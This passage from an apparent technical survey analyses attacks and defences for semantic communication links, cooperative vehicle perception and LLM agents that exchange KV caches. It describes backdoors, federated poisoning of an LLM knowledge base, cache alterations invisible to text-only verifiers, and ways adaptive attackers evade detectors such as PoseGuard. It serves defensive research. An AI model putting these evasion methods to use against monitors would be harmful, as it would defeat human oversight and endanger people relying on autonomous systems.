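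Sagduyu and colleagues defend against the radio trigger by adding training updates to the ordinary and poisoned ones, using signals that contain a trigger waveform but keep their correct labels. The defender doesn't know the attacker's waveform, so it generates others independently. The defence reduced the attack's success rate to about the level of guessing. Average accuracy was 0.32 percent higher than without any attack or defence, and PSNR was 1.01 dB higher. The researchers suggest that the additional disturbances helped the receiver generalise. Training an undefended receiver with the same number of additional updates would show how much of the gain came from longer training.

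The result depends on the defender controlling the labels in part of the training, which would not be the case if the attacker had supplied the finished model. It also depends on the defender's waveforms coming from the same random process as the attacker's, so the test does not show whether the receiver would resist a trigger built differently, such as one that resembles a genuine code. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* lists a related method, Poison Immunity, that creates poisoned samples during training, and names slower training and poorer convergence as its drawbacks.

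### Signed knowledge and secure updates

For knowledge bases, Zhang, Liang and colleagues recommend that each update carry its source, time and verification status, so that operators can isolate suspicious entries or return to an earlier state. A signature shows who released an update, but the vehicle must still trust the publisher to check what it signs, and the publisher must trust its own sources. In the apple example, an honest publisher might sign all 170 new entries because each is true.

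If operators discover after 30 days that an entry was false, and do not know exactly which entries to delete, restoring the earlier knowledge base also removes 30 days of sound updates. They must restore it at both ends, or the repair will desynchronise the link. Zhang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that open networks may lack strong evidence of where knowledge came from, and that no standard benchmark exists for testing the robustness of semantic knowledge bases.

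A language model used as shared knowledge has no separate entries to sign. *Synchronizing LLM-based semantic knowledge bases via secure federated fine-tuning in semantic communication* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for many clients to update such a model together. Each client trains a small matrix of changes and encrypts the part belonging to the model's last attention layer, which the researchers consider the most important for meaning. The encryption is homomorphic, so the server can average the encrypted parts without reading them. An authentication code on each message shows which client sent it.

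Two further steps are meant to limit poisoning. The server computes the median of the clients' unencrypted matrices and accepts only the clients closest to it. Each client then mixes the new average with its own matrix *B*:

new *B* = α · (average) + (1 − α) · *B*

Here α is the correlation between the two matrices, or zero if the correlation is negative. An average that correlates weakly or negatively with the client's own matrix therefore has little or no effect.

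The server checks only the unencrypted part, so a malicious client could keep that part ordinary and put the poison in the encrypted part, which the server can't inspect and which matters most for meaning. The mixing step gives some protection but may let a subtle backdoor through. If the poisoned average still has a correlation of 0.9 with a client's own matrix, that client adopts 90 percent of the average.

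Li and colleagues also assume that a key centre distributes all keys with perfect security and that the server does not collude with any client. All clients share the key that decrypts the averaged matrix, and the researchers assume that an attacker who manipulates a client cannot read the keys stored on it. That is plausible if the attacker has only added false examples to the client's training data, but much less so if the attacker has taken over the device.

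In tests with 100 clients and four language tasks, the method kept 98.4 percent of the average score of ordinary federated training, although it took considerably longer. One unusual result raises this figure. On a sentiment task with data divided very unevenly among clients, ordinary training scored 50.9 percent, barely better than chance, while the secure method scored 66.8 percent. Without that result, the figure falls to about 96.5 percent. None of the reported tests includes a poisoned client, so they don't show how much poisoning the method stops.

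The median check may also exclude honest clients. If most vehicles drive in a warm city and a few in the mountains, the mountain vehicles' updates will differ from the median because their road conditions are different. The server would then reject the vehicles whose training data includes snow-covered stop signs.

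## Why silent changes in behaviour endanger autonomous decisions

Zhang, Liang and colleagues write that an attack on a semantic link may cause an open failure of the task or a silent behavioural shift, a change in what the receiver concludes or does that sets off no alarm. They consider such attacks especially dangerous when a machine acts on the decoded meaning by itself. The survey argues for this claim but doesn't measure it. The case for fearing the silent shift more than the open failure rests on five premises:

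1. The machine acts before any person reads the message.
2. The system's alarms monitor bits and packets, not meaning.
3. The wrong output looks plausible.
4. The attacker chooses when the machine errs and in which direction.
5. Feedback and other machines carry the error further.

### Which systems meet the premises

Nobody reads the messages of the vehicle approaching the bend, and no person could review ten decisions a second. A person does see the output in remote driving, or when a doctor examines a transmitted scan, but this helps only if the output reveals the manipulation. Sagduyu and colleagues tested a radio backdoor that left the picture correct but made the label wrong, so a viewer who compared the two could notice. The backdoor in *CSBA* removes the object from the picture, so a viewer would see an ordinary road.

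Alarms that monitor only bits and packets miss a doctored sign or a false entry in a knowledge base, because neither causes a transmission error. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also describe attackers who exploit the link's rules by lowering semantic quality, but not quite enough to trigger a retransmission. But the attacks simulated by Tahenni and colleagues sharply raised the bit error rate, and the increase grew as the signal got stronger relative to the noise.

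How plausible a wrong output looks depends on what the receiver produces. If a decoder can only name one of three signs, every wrong answer is plausible, since "clear" is an ordinary reading. A receiver that maps the surrounding traffic is harder to fool. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) repeated an older untargeted attack on vehicles that share sensor data. The attack added an average of 56 false objects to each frame, including vehicles off the road or facing the wrong way. A detector called CAD, which compares the vehicles' maps of free and occupied space, caught every attacked frame. It also caught around 90 percent of the anomalies from the paper's own attacks, which add or remove a single vehicle in a believable place. An object can look plausible to a person and still conflict with what other vehicles observe.

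Attackers often have less control over timing and direction than the argument assumes. They don't choose the direction of the error in an untargeted attack, or the moment a backdoor activates if every stop sign triggers it. The traffic also has to suit the attack. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, kept 102 of 120 simulated scenes after requiring, among other things, a car within 10 metres of the victim that an attacker could make appear to drift into the victim's lane. Hiding an obstacle is harder because it requires a real obstacle in the victim's path.

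A single false "clear" can cause a crash at a junction, so the argument doesn't strictly depend on errors spreading. When they do spread, through feedback and other machines, the harm is larger and harder to trace. The argument doesn't apply to a sensor network that only records what it receives, at least until someone acts on the records.

### How long an audit takes to notice

Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second and normally gets 1 percent of them wrong. An attack raises the error rate to 3 percent. Engineers audit one decision in 1,000, comparing it with the correct answer, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The usual approximation for the number of audited decisions is

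*n* = ((1.645 · √(0.01 · 0.99) + 0.842 · √(0.03 · 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01))² ≈ 236

The factors 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. The engineers audit one decision every 100 seconds, so 236 audits take a little over six and a half hours. In that time the controller makes 236,000 decisions, and the attack adds about 4,700 wrong ones.

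The approximation is slightly optimistic for such rare errors. An exact calculation gives about 262 audits, or 7.3 hours. A sequential test, which reconsiders the evidence after every audit, would shorten the average wait to roughly four hours if it began when the attack did. The audit rate and the size of the attack matter much more than the choice of test:

| Error rate under attack | Decisions audited | Audits needed | Time | Extra wrong decisions |
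|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 in 1,000 | 236 | 6.6 hours | 4,720 |
| 3% | 1 in 100 | 236 | 39 minutes | 472 |
| 3% | All | 236 | 24 seconds | 5 |
| 1.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,830 | 79 hours | 14,150 |

The last row shows why an attacker might prefer the weaker attack. It causes a quarter as many extra errors per hour but takes twelve times as long to detect, so it does three times as much damage before then.

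The audit can miss a short attack. In ten minutes at the 3 percent rate, the controller makes 120 extra wrong decisions, while the engineers audit six decisions and have an 83 percent chance of finding all six correct. The attacker can also make the errors consecutive. An isolated wrong decision lasts a tenth of a second and may do no harm because the next decision corrects it, but 30 in a row cause three seconds of wrong driving.

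Pooling audits from a fleet helps against some attacks. If 1,000 vehicles suffer the same attack, auditing one decision in 1,000 yields ten results a second across the fleet, and the engineers need only 24 seconds to detect the attack. If the attack affects only one vehicle, its errors barely change the fleet's average. Testing each vehicle separately avoids this problem but produces false alarms. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in every 236 audits, a fleet of 1,000 would have about 180 false alarms a day.

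When a link fails visibly, the vehicle can respond without an audit. If it expects ten messages a second and begins a safe stop after three are missing, it reacts in 0.3 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, it travels about four metres in that time and makes no decisions based on false messages. This comparison assumes that the vehicle can stop safely where it is.

### Closed-loop evidence from vehicles

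In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's reaction changes what it senses next, so an error can grow or correct itself. Most attack experiments on semantic links stopped at a wrong label or a bad picture, without testing how a vehicle would react.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested vehicles that share learned feature maps, which have much the same role as latent codes. Each vehicle combines the features it receives with its own to detect surrounding traffic. The attacker controls one of these vehicles, so its false features carry a valid identity and pass authentication. They make the victim misplace a real car by at most half a metre per frame, rather than detect one that doesn't exist. In recorded scenes, these shifts led to a position error of about 1.4 metres in the victim's tracking software, and then to an average error of three to five metres in the misplaced car's predicted path.

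The researchers repeated the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator. When they shifted a car from the neighbouring lane toward the victim's lane, the victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs. It lost 11.7 kilometres per hour on average, about half its speed, within a second. When they shifted a stopped car out of the lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. The time remaining before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and to 0.1 seconds in the worst run. Because the samples are small, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 43 to 95 percent for false braking and 12 to 74 percent for late braking. Still, the runs show that a shift too small to look suspicious in any single frame can change how a vehicle drives.

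Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. Of these, 374 were attackers and another 150 adjusted their speed in response to messages they received. The attackers falsified ordinary structured messages, such as position and speed reports, rather than latent codes. The experiment is still relevant because it tracks what happens after a vehicle acts on a false meaning.

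Without an attack, the simulation produced 66 collisions. False reports of speed and motion raised the number to 105, while eight other groups of attacks gave between 60 and 76. Each case ran only once, with fixed random seeds. If collisions varied like independent events, a difference of 20 between two runs would not be unusual, so only the result for speed and motion stands out. In 17 of the 105 collisions, at least one vehicle was following an attacked message at the time. The other 88 are still 22 more than the total without an attack. These 22 extra collisions may be due to knock-on effects or chance.

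In one recorded sequence, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. A second vehicle started moving in response and truthfully reported its movement, and that report made a third vehicle set off. Less than a second passed between the false report and the arrival of the true one. A check of the second message would have found nothing wrong, because every value in it was correct.

Behaviour can also change without affecting the number of collisions. False vehicle dimensions left the total at 66 collisions, but encounters in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding rose from 794 to 861. The increase suggests that behaviour changed, but with only one run, chance can't be ruled out here either.

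The simulated vehicles were easier to mislead than most real ones because Gaber and colleagues disabled the simulator's check for a safe following speed whenever a vehicle was following a command based on messages it had received. In one case, a stationary attacker claimed to be travelling at 46 metres per second (166 kilometres per hour), and the vehicle behind accelerated into it. An ordinary collision-avoidance radar would have had a good chance of preventing that crash.

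All these vehicles existed only in software. The 2023 paper on data fabrication also relied on emulation, but used more realistic material. It emulated scenes from a dataset called Adv-MCity with Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In one scene, Apollo stopped for a vehicle that did not exist. In another, the attack hid a real vehicle while the victim was merging into traffic. The hidden vehicle reappeared in the last five of 50 frames, too late for the victim to avoid it, and Apollo reported a collision.

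### Software agents that exchange latent states

Agents built on language models can also exchange latent states instead of text. They usually pass on the KV cache, the numbers a model stores about the text it has already processed. The cache preserves details that a written summary would lose, but a person can't read it.

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) gave several specialist agents different pieces of evidence. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short readable statement and its cache. The coordinator answered 33.8 percent of 65 questions correctly with the caches and 23.1 percent with text alone. The researchers describe the statistical support for this seven-question difference as weak.

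An attacker who knew the model then altered the caches without altering the readable statements. Accuracy fell from 32.3 to 7.7 percent. A verifier that read only the statements could not detect the change. In a second test with 100 questions, accuracy fell from 47 to 16 percent, and a filter for caches of unusual magnitude rejected none of the altered ones.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, misled a group of four agents with malicious text and recorded how their internal states changed. They then added similar changes to the agents' states in runs without malicious text. On school mathematics problems, their strongest method reduced accuracy from 87 percent to between 3 and 20 percent when it altered the caches passed between agents. Simpler methods had mixed results, and one left accuracy slightly higher at one handoff. The main results come from the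 most damaging settings the researchers found that still produced valid answers, so a typical attempt would probably do less harm.

A monitor that only reads messages would miss a drop this large, but an auditor who checks the agents' answers would soon notice it. A group that normally gets 87 percent of problems right would get three audited problems in a row wrong only about once in 450 times. The attacker also needs access to the agents' internal states, for example through compromised servers. In both experiments the agents only answered questions, so neither shows what would happen if they controlled a machine.

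### Independent sensors, visible outages and innocent causes

A vehicle can check the link against its own sensors, so a false camera report of a clear lane need not cause a crash if the vehicle's radar detects a stopped car. However, the attack on shared features succeeded even against cars that the victim could see, because the victim had merged its own features with the received ones and the attacker's features outweighed them. An independent sensor provides protection only if the system keeps its reading separate long enough to compare it with the received data. The vehicle also can't make this comparison beyond the bend, where it most needs the camera's report, because its own sensors can't see there.

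Visible outages can also be dangerous. A car that loses its link may pull over safely, but it could also stop on a railway crossing. A drone has to stay in the air or land, with limited battery power. *From Static to Adaptive Defense* (2025) treats denial of service as a severe threat to drone swarms, even though such attacks are easy to notice. An automatic safe stop also gives a jammer an easy way to halt traffic. Still, designers can plan a response to a visible failure, and the machine can detect when to start it.

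These attacks may never have happened outside research, but that would be only weak evidence that semantic links are safe, because the links are hardly used outside laboratories. Investigators would also be likely to mistake a successful silent attack for an ordinary fault. The attacks measured here took place in simulators, on recorded data and on laboratory systems, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often criminals or hostile states would attempt them.

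Such faults are common enough to make the mistake understandable. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) tested cooperating vehicles on 32 routes, including conditions with delayed messages and errors in the vehicles' reported positions, and found potential vulnerabilities in key components. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so an uncorrected delay of a tenth of a second misplaces it by almost three times the half-metre that Zhang, Zhang and Mao allowed their attacker in each frame.

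The cause may not matter for the immediate response. *CATS* (2025), a security framework for cooperating vehicles, is designed to remove misinformation whether it comes from a faulty sensor or an attacker. In its example, a vehicle receives a false report of someone running a red light, which it should ignore in either case. The cause matters afterward, because replacing a sensor won't stop an attacker.

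### Making a silent shift visible

Monitoring the task means watching what the machine does as well as what it receives. *AgentShield* (2026) does this for software agents that operate tools, partly by planting decoys that an agent has no reason to touch in a normal task. It raised an alarm in only 26 to 37 percent of attempted attacks, but in 91 to 100 percent of those that succeeded against commercial models. The second range is more useful because an attack that the agent ignores leaves no harmful action to detect. *AgentShield* raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent per run. It was tested on attacks written as text instructions, and a vehicle has no obvious equivalent of a decoy. A vehicle could instead record events such as hard braking when its own radar shows no obstacle.

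Cross-checks work best when they focus on decisions that matter. Zhang, Zhang and Mao's detector, PoseGuard, first selects the objects that could affect the vehicle's planned path. For each object, it compares the position estimated from all shared features with the position estimated from the vehicle's own sensors. If the two positions disagree, it examines each sender's features around that object. Detectors that average over the whole scene missed the attack because it changed less than 0.3 percent of the feature map.

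A receiver can also report its confidence and slow the vehicle when that confidence is low. If the receiver is calibrated, it is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90 percent confidence. Calibration can help with snow or a dirty lens, but engineers calibrate on ordinary data, and an attacker can raise the receiver's confidence in a false reading. In the 2023 attacks on shared features, false vehicles received confidence scores above 0.8, so high confidence is weak evidence that a message is genuine.

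After an alarm, the machine needs a safe fallback. Brito and Baquero attached an authentication tag to each cache, and the coordinator accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. In the 100-question test, it then either ignored the affected specialist or used only its readable statement. It answered 45 or 46 percent of the questions correctly, close to the 47 percent without an attack. The tag exposes changes made after the specialist sends its cache, but not a malicious specialist that signs its own false state.

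As a fallback, a vehicle could drive slowly enough to stop within the range of its own sensors. If that range is ten metres, and the vehicle needs half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can travel at about 30 kilometres per hour. It could also act on "stop" at once but speed up on "clear" only when its own sensors confirm that the road is clear. An attacker who steers the decoder to "clear" would then gain little. The vehicle would lose some of the time the link was supposed to save, and an attacker could still make it brake unnecessarily.

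Monitoring has to keep pace with driving. In *SafeCoop* (2025), simulated vehicles cooperate in natural language, and the defence agents use a larger language model than the driving agents. The simulator pauses until every model has answered, whereas real traffic would keep moving. PoseGuard adds less than 5 milliseconds per frame, although the researchers measured this on a server. Tahenni and colleagues report a similar figure, 4.7 milliseconds, for their defence at the base station.

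### Detectors against attackers who know about them

PoseGuard detected 58 to 84 percent of the multi-frame attacks on simulated scenes with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, compared with at most 13 percent for earlier detectors. It detected only 49 to 53 percent on data from real sensors, but detected the attack in all 22 CARLA runs. A 5 percent rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds if the detector examined one object in each of ten frames a second. PoseGuard's earlier selection steps should considerably reduce these false alarms.

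An attacker who knows about PoseGuard can often evade it by using a weaker attack. The detector responds mainly to the extra strength the attacker gives the false features so that they outweigh everyone else's. In single-frame tests without this amplification, PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15 percent of attacks on simulated data. The weaker attack still moved the car close to the intended position in 42 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 75 to 94 percent for the full attack. Another closed-loop test is needed to determine whether the weaker attack can still make a vehicle brake.

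Earlier detectors have similar problems. CARLO, which looks for laser points that seem to pass through solid objects, detected one attack 77.7 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9 percent. When the attacker limited such points, detection fell to 63.8 percent and false alarms rose to 14.7 percent, while the attack's success rate dropped by only 5.6 percent. *GCP* (2025) argues that detectors that look for outliers among vehicles can miss subtle changes and generally ignore changes over time. *CP-Guard+* (2025) trains its detector on simulated attacks and acknowledges that it did not consider attackers who optimise against the detector. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) has since tested an adaptive attack against GCP, CAD and two other detectors.

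How well a filter protects the latent states that software agents exchange depends on how the attacker prepares. Brito and Baquero's magnitude filter worked against the crude alterations they tried, but not against ones designed to keep a normal magnitude. They also tested a trained filter against an attacker who optimised against it, and it did no better than discarding the same number of caches at random.

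A check keeps working longer when it relies partly on data the attacker cannot change. An attacker who knows about CAD can send a false map of free space to create confusion, but cannot alter what the victim's own sensors record. Using only the victim's map, CAD found between 24 and 78 percent of false or missing objects, depending on the attack. These figures include ordinary perception errors, and the low rates come from attacks that hide a vehicle, which are the most likely to end in a collision.
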